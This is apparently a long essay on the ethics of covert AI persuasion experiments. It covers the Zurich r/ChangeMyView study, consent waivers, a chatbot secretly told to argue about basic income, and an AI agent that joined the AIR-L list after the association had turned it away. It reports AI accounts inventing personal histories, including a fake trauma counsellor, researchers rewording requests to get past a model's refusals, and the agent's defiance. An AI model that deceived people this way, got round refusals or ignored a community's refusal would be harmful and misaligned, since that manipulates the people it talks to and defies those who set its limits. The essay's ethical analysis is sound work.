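In authorised deception, researchers tell people before the study that they may be misled about some of it, and only those who agree take part. The aim is to restore consent while keeping the useful part of deception. In *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, Clarke argues that deceptive techniques are incompatible with informed consent as it is usually defined in research ethics, but that some participants can still choose rationally and autonomously to join a study that deceives them.

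Warning participants that they may be deceived answers most of the argument that deception wrongs them. A participant who accepts the warning has agreed to take part on those terms, much as a poker player accepts being bluffed. The warning does less about distress, because people can't judge a risk that nobody has described to them. As for trust, researchers who give the warning have at least kept their word, but participants may still expect to be tricked in the next study.

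Warning people that they might be deceived could spoil the experiment. Ortmann and Hertwig found eight relevant studies. People who were told only that some deception might occur generally behaved no differently from people who had received no warning. Their behaviour often did differ when they were told that deception would definitely occur, or what the experiment was really about. One of the researchers suspected that the vague warning made no difference because participants already assumed they might be deceived. If so, it might have a larger effect on people who don't assume this, such as the members of a forum.

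The evidence also leaves researchers with a trade-off over how specific a warning to give participants. A vague warning seems to affect the results little, but it doesn't tell people much about what they are accepting. "You may be misled" hardly prepares anyone for software that infers their age and ethnicity from old posts, or for a false account of sexual abuse. A more specific warning makes consent better informed but may well change the results.

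Authorised deception also requires researchers to contact people before the study. They could invite forum members to join a panel and warn them that, at some point in the next year, an account they argue with may be part of an experiment. The researchers could then reply only to panel members' posts. This design would not provide evidence about people who had not volunteered, which the Zurich team wanted. Other people could also still read or join the discussion without having agreed to be deceived, and panel members can't waive the forum's ban on bots on their behalf.

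### When the confederate is a language model

For decades, psychologists used actors with false identities, such as the confederate in Milgram's experiments. A defender of covert AI research could fairly ask what is new about giving an AI a false identity.

Human confederates can deceive only a few people at a time, whereas the Zurich team used language models to post 1,783 comments in about four months. Human confederates can also object. Ortmann and Hertwig cite a study in which both the research assistants who played confederates and the people they deceived showed severe negative emotions. An assistant asked to tell a stranger a false story of abuse may refuse or go to the head of department. Language models sometimes refuse too, but researchers can rewrite the request, and the Zurich team told its profiling model that the users had consented.

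Tailoring makes the deception harder to review. An actor usually works from a script that a committee can read before the study begins. A language model writes a new reply for each person, so the committee can read only the instructions and perhaps some samples. In the Zurich study, only the team's own reader checked the replies before they went out, and that reader approved the model's false claim to be a trauma counsellor.

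In a persuasion study, an invented life also serves as evidence. Milgram's actor had to seem like an ordinary participant to make the situation believable, but he did not offer his past as evidence for anything. Nightroute's eleven invented years of driving were a reason to change one's mind about bus fares. To undo that influence, a debriefing has to reveal that the driver was fictional and also persuade Dana to reconsider a conclusion she may by now hold for other reasons, having forgotten where it came from.

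The hardest difference to assess is the false belief about what one is talking to. Dana spent time answering nightroute, perhaps sympathised with it, and perhaps hoped to change its mind in return. Many people would want to know that they were doing this for a program, even if a good argument is equally good whoever or whatever produced it. This supports the argument from consent whether or not anyone is upset. It is weaker evidence of harm, and it would not justify treating an account with no biography as severely as one that claimed to have survived rape.

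Sen and colleagues compare covert bot experiments to medical challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or drug. Those researchers have to show that no other method would work, use the lowest dose that will answer the question, and stop the infection from spreading outside the study. The analogy is imperfect, because an opinion is not a disease and people in medical trials have consented. But it suggests that a reviewer could sensibly ask first whether another method would work, then whether the study uses as little deception as it can, and then whether it exposes people outside the study. Hiding that an account is run by AI involves less deception than also inventing a personal history for it, and an account that posts in public exposes everyone who reads the thread.

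Approving a study before it begins is probably not enough. A committee that has read an actor's script knows roughly what participants will hear, but it can't read a language model's replies in advance. A condition such as "no invented biographies" therefore means little unless someone independent of the research team reads the replies while the study is running and can stop it.

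## When consent may be waived, and whether secrecy is needed

In the United States, an ethics committee may let researchers study people without their consent if the study meets five conditions. American rules did not apply in Zurich, but they give a precise way to examine the researchers' claim that they could not have asked for consent first.

### The American conditions

If a board waives consent, researchers need not ask people beforehand at all. A board can also let researchers ask for consent while leaving out some of the usual information, such as the study's purpose. In either case, under the Code of Federal Regulations, it must find and document that:

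1. the research involves no more than minimal risk to the people it studies;
2. researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
3. if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the research with the identities removed;
4. the waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare;
5. whenever appropriate, researchers will give people further relevant information afterwards.

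Risk is minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

Some research can avoid full review, including "benign behavioral interventions" on adults, such as having people play an online game or solve puzzles in a noisy room. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to do significant lasting harm. The researchers must also have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Participants must agree beforehand to the intervention and to the collection of their data. If the researchers plan to deceive them about the nature or purpose of the study, participants must also agree to the deception after being told that they will be unaware of or misled about that nature or purpose.

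A team therefore can't skip both consent and review. A board must make all five findings before it waives consent, and the exemption from full review applies only if participants have agreed.

The Zurich experiment could not have used the exemption, because nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. An advisory committee to the US health department described a similar case in its recommendations (HHS, 2017). If researchers change the timing of a pedestrian crossing signal and film how people react, the study is not exempt unless the pedestrians agreed in advance. The Zurich team also could not be sure that the people it replied to were adults, because at best it had ages estimated by a model.

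### Hurst's conditions

Samia Hurst, the bioethicist who discussed the Zurich case with Horizons, gave a shorter list. Researchers may go without consent if the risk is low, if no other scientific method can answer the question, and if the knowledge seems worth it. They must then tell people as soon as possible that they were studied without their consent, explain why, and let them withdraw their data. (She treats permission from the community as a separate requirement.)

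Her list differs from the American one in two ways that matter here. She requires a chance to withdraw data, while the American waiver conditions require only "additional pertinent information", and only when appropriate. She also makes the value of the knowledge a condition of waiving consent, whereas an American board considers that value when deciding whether to approve the study overall.

Under the American rule on weighing risks, a board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the study's risks. This is awkward for persuasion research, because a covert experiment might teach propagandists which arguments work best, and the board is not supposed to weigh that against it. A board could consider this concern under Hurst's question about whether the knowledge is worth having.

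### Applying them to the Zurich study

Reasonable reviewers could disagree about the risk, depending on whose daily life they compare it with. Compared with the daily life of people on a debate forum, one more argument adds little risk, because they already expect strangers to contradict them, and some of those strangers lie. But UNMC's *Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization*, the policy of a medical university in Nebraska, uses the daily life of the average person in the general population as the standard. On that reading, researchers could not excuse a harsh message by pointing out that the forum was already harsh.

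The definition also refers to the harm that reviewers can anticipate, which depends on what the researchers show them. A board could in good faith have found the risk minimal if it had read only about "values based arguments", but probably not if it had read the fake trauma counsellor's comments. A third difficulty is that risk judged one person at a time may stay minimal however many people the accounts talk to, even when the team can expect that someone among hundreds will be badly upset.

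**Privacy.** The condition on identifiable information may not have applied. The regulations define private information mainly as behaviour that people reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, or facts they supplied for a specific purpose and expect to stay confidential, and posts on a public forum fit neither description. A reviewer could answer that the researchers created new information when a model inferred Dana's age and working hours from a hundred remarks, and the rules do cover researchers who "generate" identifiable private information. But an inference from public posts doesn't easily fit the definition, and many users write under pseudonyms. This is a weakness in the rule, since people may mind such inferences more than they mind researchers reading their posts.

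**Rights and welfare.** If the rights in this condition included a right to decide whether to take part in research, every waiver would affect it and no study could qualify, so boards must have other rights in mind. r/ChangeMyView also protected its users by banning undisclosed AI, and that ban seems relevant to their rights. Users who chose the forum because it excluded bots had already decided whom to talk to, and a waiver would let researchers overrule that decision. A reviewer could still regard the ban as a house rule with no bearing on anyone's rights.

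**Information afterwards.** The team wrote to the moderators after the experiment and offered to debrief the forum. An American board might have accepted such a plan. Hurst's condition is harder to meet, because she wants people to have a real chance to withdraw their data, and the team had already drafted its results by then. Neither test gives much protection to people who read the comments without replying. The researchers obtain no information about these readers, so they would usually not count as human subjects under the American rules.

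**Value.** The team wanted to learn how AI compares with people at persuasion. That knowledge is important, but the study could not provide much of it because the team never randomly assigned anyone to receive a human reply. A reviewer who noticed this before the experiment could have refused a waiver on Hurst's test while still considering the topic important, or could have asked the team to add a human condition. Bad design is an ethical problem here because people bear the burdens of the study whether or not it can answer its question.

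### What "practicably" means

The remaining American condition is that researchers could not practicably do the study without a waiver. This condition is the hardest to judge, and the Zurich team based most of its defence on it.

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) tells its staff that the condition concerns the research itself, though researchers sometimes think it concerns how difficult it would be to get consent. A study may qualify even if researchers could reach every participant, as long as asking for consent would make the study impossible or threaten the scientific validity of its results. The Zurich team could have used this argument. It could easily have messaged each user, but those users would then no longer have been unsuspecting.

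Under the same guidance, researchers who have yet to collect their data should give a thorough justification, since they could normally ask people first. Some universities specify what the justification must show. Brigham Young University's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, for example, requires investigators who want to deceive people to demonstrate that the alternatives are inadequate.

Whether researchers can pass the test depends on how they word the question. The Zurich team had many alternatives to secrecy if it wanted to know how persuasive AI is, but secrecy was unavoidable if it wanted to know how people respond to an AI when they don't know a study exists. Any team could therefore pass by writing secrecy into its research question. Hurst's version has the same loophole, since she too asks whether another method could answer "the question".

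A reviewer can close the loophole by listing the separate questions the researchers hope to answer and asking which need secrecy. The Zurich team wanted to know whether AI persuades better than people, whether personal details help, whether AI can persuade people who take it for a person, and how all this works among people who never volunteered. Only the last question requires researchers to hide the study itself, though others may require them to hide something from people who have agreed to take part.

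Personalisation, for example, can be studied without secret profiling, because researchers can ask consenting participants for their age and politics instead of inferring them from old posts. Researchers had already done this before the Zurich accounts began posting. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) cites a June 2024 paper by Hackenburg and Margetts as showing that targeted political messages had little consistent advantage over generic ones. Other work at the time was more favourable to personalisation, so it was an open question whether personalisation made messages more persuasive.

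### Eight weeks with a secretly persuasive chatbot

The most ambitious attempt to study hidden persuasion with consent is the field experiment by Velez and colleagues. In the summer of 2026 they emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. These people used the team's own chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning trips. It looked and worked much like a commercial assistant and ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After about four weeks, when people had got used to it, the team randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

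- 1,422 people used a version with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary version.
- 632 people used the ordinary version and, at the end, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Under the secret instructions, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation, whenever the user was already discussing jobs, money, taxes or automation. Otherwise, it was to leave the subject alone. The team chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to many everyday topics. Participants received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

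After eight weeks, the secret arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval ran from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. In a hypothetical referendum, these effects would shift the vote by one and 21 percentage points, though the smaller shift is too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

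Many people never encountered the argument. After five weeks, only a third of those with the secret version had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The team then gave all three groups a daily economics story and suggested economic topics for conversation, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. Some of those mentions were neutral or hedged, so only 44% of the secret group had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side.

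Rarity explains only part of the small effect. The instructions raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points among those who completed the final survey. If the instructions worked only through those conversations, the effect on the people who heard the argument because of them was

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations. The open conversation was still about five times as effective. So of the roughly tenfold difference, a factor of two comes from people not hearing the argument and a factor of five from the argument doing less when they did. This is not very surprising. The sentences about basic income in a secretly persuasive conversation came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one, and people had come to talk about something else.

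Timing probably matters as well. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but many people had heard the secret argument days or weeks before the survey. Among participants who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the secret version's effect was 0.099. The researchers found this pattern after the fact, and these people may differ from the rest. They had planned a survey four weeks later to see how long each effect lasted, but dropped it because the first effect was so small. The comparison therefore does not show that one open conversation does ten times as much *lasting* harm or good.

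A shorter trial on the same platform was less reassuring. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It secretly argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. By the end of September the difference was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant. The subject was different and the researchers had not registered the trial in advance, but it suggests that hidden persuasion can work reasonably well when the conversation is certain to happen, as it is on r/ChangeMyView, where users start the discussions themselves.

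### What the participants had agreed to

All participants gave informed consent at the start of the first survey. The researchers told them how long the study would last, what it paid, how to begin using the platform and that they might be exposed to persuasive information. The researchers did not disclose that the assistant might be working against a participant's opinion, and they told the models to keep the instructions confidential. They do not mention debriefing in their paper, so it is unclear whether participants ever learned which version they had used.

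A warning about persuasive information is more than Dana got, and it would let participants who disliked the idea decline, but it may not be enough. Most people who read it would probably expect a political message they could recognise, not persuasion by an assistant they had spent a month learning to trust. One American university's rules, UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023), allow exempt deception only if the withheld information is unlikely to make a meaningful difference to people's willingness to take part. Nobody asked the participants whether they would have enrolled had they known. Some surely would have, for the money and the free chatbot, but others might have refused.

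The boards at Yale and Columbia both found the study exempt, though Velez and colleagues do not name the category. The exemption for benign behavioural interventions looks like a poor fit, because it covers only "brief" interventions and the hidden argument lasted eight weeks. In the recommendations that HHS published, the advisory committee thought that a brief intervention should last at most a few hours on a single day. It considered a study that played music every night for two weeks in the rooms of nursing-home patients who had agreed to it, and judged it benign but too long to be exempt.

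There are several possible explanations. The committee's recommendations do not bind a board. A private funder, Coefficient Giving, paid for the experiment, so the boards may have had more freedom than the federal categories allow. Universities also have their own exemptions. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* lists one called "FLEX Exempt" alongside the federal categories that can cover deception agreed to in advance. Whichever explanation is correct, two experienced boards thought that a large experiment in secret political persuasion did not need full review, and a veto is of little use if boards classify such studies as exempt.

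To protect users, the researchers used software that alerted them immediately to unsafe conversations so that they could respond. In the social media trial, the chatbot also had to drop its argument if a user showed signs of distress. The Zurich accounts posted publicly to strangers about subjects that included sexual violence, and anyone was much less likely to notice if a reader was upset.

### An AI posing as a person

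All participants in the chatbot experiment knew they were using an AI, so the experiment cannot show what an AI can do while posing as a person. An honest chatbot can't claim nightroute's eleven years of driving, or appear to be one of many ordinary people who happen to agree.

This difference could make people either easier or harder to persuade. A stranger with a moving story may be more persuasive than a machine, or people may put more trust in an assistant that has been helping them for weeks. The experiment is good evidence about a company that quietly instructs its chatbot to promote a policy, but it provides little evidence about a propagandist running false accounts in a place where people have asked for arguments.

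But researchers can study disguise with consent. Hackenburg and colleagues did so by leaving participants unsure whether their partner was a person or a machine. Velez and colleagues cite another example, a 2025 paper by Boissin and others whose title reports that conversations with language models reduce belief in conspiracies "even when the AI is perceived as human". A team could go further and ask people to consent to a partner that may lie about its past, then randomly assign some of them to an AI with an invented career and others to an AI without one. This would measure how much a false biography adds to persuasion. The Zurich team could not measure this because its accounts mixed arguments based on invented biographies with impersonal ones and did not assign them at random.

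This approach cannot show how people behave when they have no reason to think about research. They may be less suspicious or less polite, and they may ignore a message that a paid participant would read to the end.

### Other designs

Participants in the experiment by Shen and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI but weren't told its aims. Each of the 1,035 people, recruited in Britain and the United States, chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps help. Some talked to an assistant that tried to serve them, and others to one with a harmful hidden aim, such as making people depend on it or getting them to spend more. All participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before the conversation and again after five to ten exchanges.

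An ethics board approved the study, which the researchers treated as authorised deception. They kept the stakes modest, excluding subjects such as self-harm, and told each participant the assistant's hidden aim at the end. This shows that a team can study a concealed motive and still debrief everyone. But the researchers measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation, and participants were paid to talk.

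They also found that automated tools for detecting manipulation did not reliably predict how far people's beliefs moved. A general rating of how persuasive each conversation seemed did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match. When four language models were given the conversation and the person's starting belief and asked to forecast the change, the correlation was between 0.38 and 0.46. Someone who supervises a covert experiment by reading its messages can therefore catch an invented biography, but cannot reliably tell how much a reader has been affected.

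Researchers can also run a study on a real forum without disguising their accounts. In *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions*, Zhong, Phadke and colleagues (2025) used accounts openly identified as bots in two Reddit communities, r/climateskeptics and r/conspiracy, chosen partly because both allowed bots. When someone used a term common among people who deny climate change, such as "mid-Holocene", a bot replied with a polite counterargument, sometimes with a link to evidence.

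The bots posted 62 replies, of which the researchers analysed 42. The other 20 were off topic because someone had used the term in a different sense. People who denied climate change engaged more constructively when a reply contained evidence, but they did not change their minds. Some of the bots' accounts were banned, and the team moved to r/conspiracy after its bots became too conspicuous in the first community.

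The study drew too few replies to show how persuasive labelled bots are, and it had no comparable group who received a human argument. It does show that people on a sceptical forum will argue with an account labelled as a bot. Labelling resolves only one complaint, because a user who knows that an account is a bot may still not know that researchers are recording the reply. The team had also built up the accounts' reputations beforehand by chatting in gaming communities, so that the accounts would look like credible members of Reddit.

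The least intrusive method needs no contact with forum users. A laboratory takes old posts from r/ChangeMyView, has a model write replies, and pays raters to compare them with the replies people wrote at the time. OpenAI used this method in its 2024 safety report on its o1 model, and found that the model's replies were more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply about 80% to 90% of the time. The forum's moderators cited this design as more ethical when they complained about the Zurich experiment.

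Having raters judge arguments is cheap and easy to repeat with every new model, but it measures whether the raters find an argument persuasive, not whether the argument persuades anyone. The raters did not hold the view under attack, and they had nothing to lose by admitting that a reply was good. Shen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how persuasive a conversation seemed and its effect, which is a reason for caution, although their ratings came from a language model and human raters may do better.

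### Which design reveals most

The table ranks the designs by how much they could reveal about the danger that worried the Zurich team, an AI posing as a person to argue with people in public. The ranking leaves out ethics because it is meant to show what researchers would give up by being more honest.

| Rank | Design | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Covert forum experiment that also randomly assigns human replies | How people who never volunteered respond to a disguised AI | Whether opinions last, unless the team contacts people later |
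| 2 | Panel of forum users who agree in advance to be misled | How a disguised AI performs in real discussions, and what a false biography adds | How people behave without any warning, or if they would not join |
| 3 | Paid conversations with unidentified partners (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Whether AI outperforms people, and for how long opinions change | Whether such conversations would happen outside a study |
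| 4 | Secretly instructed chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | How often hidden persuasion reaches people in ordinary use, and whether they notice | What an AI can do while posing as a person |
| 5 | Hidden motives with full debriefing (Shen and colleagues) | How beliefs move when an adviser has a concealed aim | Lasting effects, or behaviour outside a paid chat |
| 6 | Openly labelled bots (Zhong and colleagues) | How a real community treats a machine that argues with it | The effect of disguise |
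| 7 | Offline ratings of replies to old posts | Which arguments sound persuasive, model by model | Whether anyone changes their mind |

The order would change with the question. For someone worried about companies steering their own chatbots, the experiment by Velez and colleagues belongs at the top. The Zurich experiment as it was run would also fall below the first row, because it had no human condition. The paid conversations are better evidence for comparing AI with people.

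The important step is from the first row to the second. A panel would consist of unusually willing people, who might read every stranger with a little more suspicion. A defender of secrecy can fairly say that nobody knows how much is lost in that step, and that the only direct way to find out is to run a covert experiment and compare.

But a reviewer deciding on a waiver needs to know what decisions the missing number would affect. Experiments with consent already show that AI can out-argue skilled people. If an unsuspecting public were somewhat easier or harder to persuade than a consenting panel, forum moderators would still want to keep out disguised bots, and a government would still have reason to require labels. A covert study would be easier to justify if a real decision depended on that difference and more honest designs had failed to establish it. Even then, the researchers would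 need to show why they had to invent a life story or profile anyone.

Researchers may also be able to observe unsuspecting people without deceiving any more of them. Platforms regularly remove fake accounts run by others, and keep records of what those accounts posted and how people replied. With a platform's help, researchers could study those conversations afterwards. They could not assign anyone at random, so they would struggle to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of whom it approached. But they would be studying real malicious actors, whom the Zurich team had to imitate.

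## Permission from communities and platforms

A waiver of consent lets an ethics committee decide for people like Dana, but it doesn't settle whether the people who run her forum or the company that owns the site accept the study. In the Zurich case, both objected, but only after the experiment was over.

### Three separate permissions

A participant's consent covers what researchers do to that one person. Community permission comes from those who run or represent the group where the study takes place. Platform permission comes from the company that operates the site, which usually states what it allows in its terms of service. On Reddit, paid administrators govern the whole site, while volunteer moderators have wide freedom to write and enforce the rules of each community, or subreddit (*Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, 2026).

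Researchers can have any one of these permissions without the others. *AppealMod* (2023) describes an experiment on r/pics, a large picture-sharing subreddit, in which a bot asked some banned users to fill in a form before moderators could see their appeals. The researchers worked closely with the moderators to design it but did not tell the users, so they had the community's permission without any user's individual consent.

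Even if a few hundred members of r/ChangeMyView agreed to be misled by AI accounts, the forum's ban on undisclosed AI would still apply. The moderators could lift that ban, but not Reddit's own rule against misleading impersonation. The 2012 experiment that altered Facebook users' News Feeds had the platform's permission because Facebook ran it.

Some teams collect more than one permission. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports a 63-day trial of a tool that helps people follow a subreddit's rules as they write. The 33 subreddits in the trial either enrolled themselves or joined at the invitation of Reddit employees. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) tested a chatbot that talked to people who had posted toxic comments in live Reddit communities, within a year or so of the Zurich experiment. The researchers went to the moderators first and then recruited 893 participants.

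### The argument for letting moderators refuse

Samia Hurst, the bioethicist who would have required the moderators' permission in the Zurich case, told Horizons that researchers who work in a community need the consent of its authority. This rule was originally meant for rural communities, but she thinks it applies equally to schools, where researchers ask the administration before they come. In both places somebody protects the space, and Reddit's moderators have taken on the same duty, so researchers should treat them the same way.

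Her argument holds only if a covert experiment can harm the group itself and not only its members, the moderators have some standing to act for the group, and the comparison with villages and schools is sound. A practical worry is that asking permission might ruin the experiment.

The first of these is the easiest to defend. If Dana stops believing that strangers on her forum are who they claim to be, she and everyone who might have argued with her lose something. Individual consent forms can't cover that loss, because it also falls on members who were never in the study. The damage can also spread beyond the forum. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) reports a survey of Reddit moderators whose organisers had written to 1,400 of 1,646 eligible subreddits by 26 April 2025, the day r/ChangeMyView learned of the Zurich experiment. The organisers didn't contact the rest, because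 the controversy had made moderators distrust outside researchers.

Researchers who accept a duty to debrief people can't blame this loss of trust on the revelation rather than the experiment, since they have to reveal the experiment themselves. Keeping it secret would avoid the loss of trust if nobody found out, but never debriefing people is a worse problem.

### Villages, schools and subreddits

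The comparison with villages comes from medicine, where ethicists have developed it in some detail. In a cluster randomised trial, researchers assign whole groups, such as villages or hospital wards, to one treatment or another. They often can't ask every member for permission, so they turn to "gatekeepers", people or bodies that can represent the group's interests.

The 2012 *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* distinguishes between giving permission for a group to take part and consenting on behalf of its members. Researchers should get a gatekeeper's permission when the trial may substantially affect the group's interests and the gatekeeper has legitimate authority to decide for it. But gatekeepers should not consent on behalf of individuals. Someone who consents for another person should know that person's values well, and normally does so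 only because the person can't decide. Neither is true of a gatekeeper in a cluster trial.

This counts against *AppealMod*, which relied on earlier work that had treated moderators' agreement as "proxy consent" for their users. Forum moderators seldom know a user's values, and the users are able to decide for themselves. The r/pics moderators were especially poorly suited to represent these users, because they had banned them and stood to gain from the bot, which was meant to reduce the moderators' workload. The form was a small imposition, and a committee might reasonably have waived consent for it, but a waiver is a different justification from proxy consent and has its own conditions. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials* recommends a waiver when researchers cannot obtain consent, and argues for a narrower view of what gatekeepers may decide.

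A moderator's "yes" can't replace Dana's consent, and the medical literature only partly supports Hurst on whether a moderator's "no" has any more force. According to *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research*, researchers may need a community's consent when it has a legitimate political authority that can speak for its members, but it is uncertain how far this extends to looser groups such as classrooms and neighbourhoods. Unlike a village council, a head teacher is not a political authority, but does have legal responsibility for the pupils. The moderators of a debate forum have neither political authority nor that kind of legal responsibility.

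### Whom do moderators represent?

Moderators generally recruit one another, so most members never voted for the people who would answer a research team's request. A single moderator may also help run several communities. *Taming Toxic Talk* began with messages to the moderators of 58 subreddits, and four individuals expressed interest. Three of them moderated more than one community and took the proposal to more than one team, and seven subreddits eventually agreed. There is nothing wrong with this, but it means a few interested moderators can give researchers access to many users.

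Members' opinions of their moderators also vary, and moderators may be trusted in some forums and disliked in others. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (Weld and Leibmann, 2024) classified the sentiment of what Reddit users wrote publicly about their own moderators. Users thought better of moderators who had been active members before joining the team and stayed active afterwards. Strict enforcement was associated with more favourable views in some kinds of community, such as news forums, than in others.

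A subreddit for people with schizophrenia is the best example of a community asking its members about research. Its rules require moderators to approve all research, but a British team collected and analysed its posts without contacting the moderators. After the team's paper came out, the moderators polled members on how to handle future requests, and members chose to keep the rule, according to Retraction Watch. The moderators also created a tag that let users opt out of having their posts studied, but nobody used it. Members may have been content to let the moderators decide, or they may not have wanted to label themselves.

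A reader who commented on that article disagreed, arguing that a "group" that objects to a study has to establish its right to decide for its individual members, which may be difficult when they are anonymous. This is a serious objection to letting a group control research that only reads public posts. A member might want their own posts studied, and the moderators' refusal would prevent that.

The objection has less force when moderators refuse a covert experiment, because refusing takes less authority than consenting on members' behalf. A moderator would have to know what Dana wants in order to consent for her, but needs only the authority to run the forum to keep nightroute off it, and moderators already use that authority when they remove spam. Members who joined under a rule against undisclosed AI have also given some sign that they want it enforced. They can press for a different rule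 or go elsewhere if they change their minds, but a research team that ignores the rule gives them no choice.

Moderators can still refuse for bad reasons. They may want to hide how they treat their members, or they may run a forum that exists to harass outsiders. Their refusal should count for less in a study of their own conduct, for much the same reason their agreement counted for little at r/pics.

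### Does asking spoil the experiment?

Researchers can ask moderators for permission without telling the members. *AppealMod* shows that a moderation team can know about an experiment throughout while users know nothing. The Zurich team could have approached the moderators of r/ChangeMyView in confidence, and the subreddit's users would have been no more suspicious than they were.

Asking moderators for permission doesn't work when they are the subjects, as the Linux maintainers were. But the Minnesota researchers could have asked a few senior people in the Linux project, who would then have stayed out of reviewing.

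The larger problem is that most communities don't say yes. For *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), a study of moderators' work, researchers asked 400 randomly chosen subreddits for their moderation logs, and only 42 shared them, even though the request involved no deception. Many of the others may have ignored the message rather than refused. Researchers who expect a poor response may also approach the communities most likely to agree. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) describes doing this for a study of a moderation tool, partly out of concern for the growing number of requests that moderators receive. Communities that agree may differ from the rest in ways that affect the results. A forum willing to host undisclosed AI accounts might have unusually relaxed members, who might be easier or harder to persuade.

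Moderators would presumably refuse covert persuasion more often than they refuse to share logs, and the moderators of r/ChangeMyView have written that they would have refused it. For a researcher who wanted to study only that forum, their refusal would have ended the project. This does not seem to be a methodological problem with asking, since the request itself would not have spoiled the experiment.

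A forum could also involve its members in the decision without spoiling the experiment. Its moderators could post a permanent notice that the forum sometimes hosts experiments in which an account may not be what it seems, and that they approve each one. This would be a collective version of authorised deception. Members who disliked the idea could leave or argue against it, and those who stayed would not know when an experiment was running or which accounts were involved. The notice might make people warier in every conversation, though, and a forum could sensibly reject the arrangement for that reason.

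Other researchers already follow community rules that reduce their pool of participants. *Needling Through the Threads* (2025), which tested software for moderators, excluded communities whose rules forbade unsolicited messages or research recruitment, and used copied discussions to avoid interfering in live ones. Its researchers held themselves to a far stricter standard than researchers who post disguised comments where the rules forbid them.

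### Disclosure is not permission

In October 2026, an AI agent introduced itself on AIR-L, a mailing list with about 7,500 subscribers. The list belongs to the Association of Internet Researchers, which publishes ethical guidelines that committees around the world consult. In its message, *Introduction* (Velvet Vale, 2026), the agent identified itself as an AI and said it had been reading the list for several weeks. It claimed no human credentials and asked whether an openly identified AI could take part in an intellectual community. It also wrote, "I respect the right of the community to determine its own membership".

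Kettemann reports in *Klopft ein KI-Agent an die Tür* that the association had already told the agent in early September that it was not welcome, and that the agent then subscribed through the automatic sign-up form. Its introductory message mentioned an earlier enquiry to the list's owner but left out the reply. The association removed the agent within hours of that message.

Members' first replies were about consent and responsibility. Julian Hopkins of the University of Glasgow wrote that whoever had created the agent should introduce it and explain the basis of what he supposed was research, so people could make an informed choice. Alex Hanna answered, "I do not consent". Another member left the list to avoid unknowingly becoming an experimental subject, according to *AI混进学术圈，人类第一反应是“叫家长”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

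The operator was a man in Oklahoma with no academic background, and nothing suggests that he was running a study. He told an interviewer that he had made the agent for companionship, knew little about most of its emails and had not directly told it to defy the list's administrators. The association's president replied that someone who builds and runs an AI is still responsible for what it does.

The AIR-L case clearly separates disclosure from permission. Once the agent had posted, nobody on the list mistook it for a person, and it had no invented career. Labeling it as an AI addressed the complaint that the Zurich accounts had posed as people, but not the complaint that they lacked permission. As Kettemann argues, the wrong lay in ignoring a refusal, not in an AI trying to join. The disclosure was also incomplete, since members did not know who was behind the agent or what would happen to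 the messages it had read.

AIR-L's archive is public, and automated programs can copy it at any time. Kettemann notes that nobody had protested about that, and suggests that a machine that behaves almost like a colleague disturbs people more than an invisible one. If he is right, some of the anger was discomfort rather than a considered view about consent. But joining a conversation is different from reading an archive, and the association had refused the agent, whereas it had never told the copying programs to stay out.

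He also raises the more practical difficulty that shutting out open agents may reward hidden ones. The operator of the next agent could conclude from AIR-L that introducing the agent was the mistake, since without the introduction it might have gone on reading for months. A community can therefore enforce a refusal only as well as it can detect those who ignore it, and AIR-L could not use its sign-up form to distinguish a rejected applicant from anyone else. Rather than give up the right to refuse, communities would do better to punish concealment more heavily. They can't impose much of a penalty on a stranger, but a university can penalize its own researchers.

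### Should the platform be able to refuse?

Platforms have the means to enforce a veto, which communities lack. Reddit's filters caught most of the Zurich accounts without help from the moderators, and a company can see account and network records that volunteers can't. If enforcement were the only consideration, the platform would be the obvious choice to hold the veto.

Requiring a platform's permission is a problem because much research on platforms is about the platforms themselves. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran the Ad Observatory, for which volunteers installed a browser extension that passed on the political advertisements they saw. Facebook cited privacy and an earlier settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the settlement did not stop the company from making exceptions for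 good-faith research in the public interest. The same month, the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch announced that it had shut down a similar project on Instagram after pressure from Facebook, which owns Instagram. Facebook denied that it had meant to sue.

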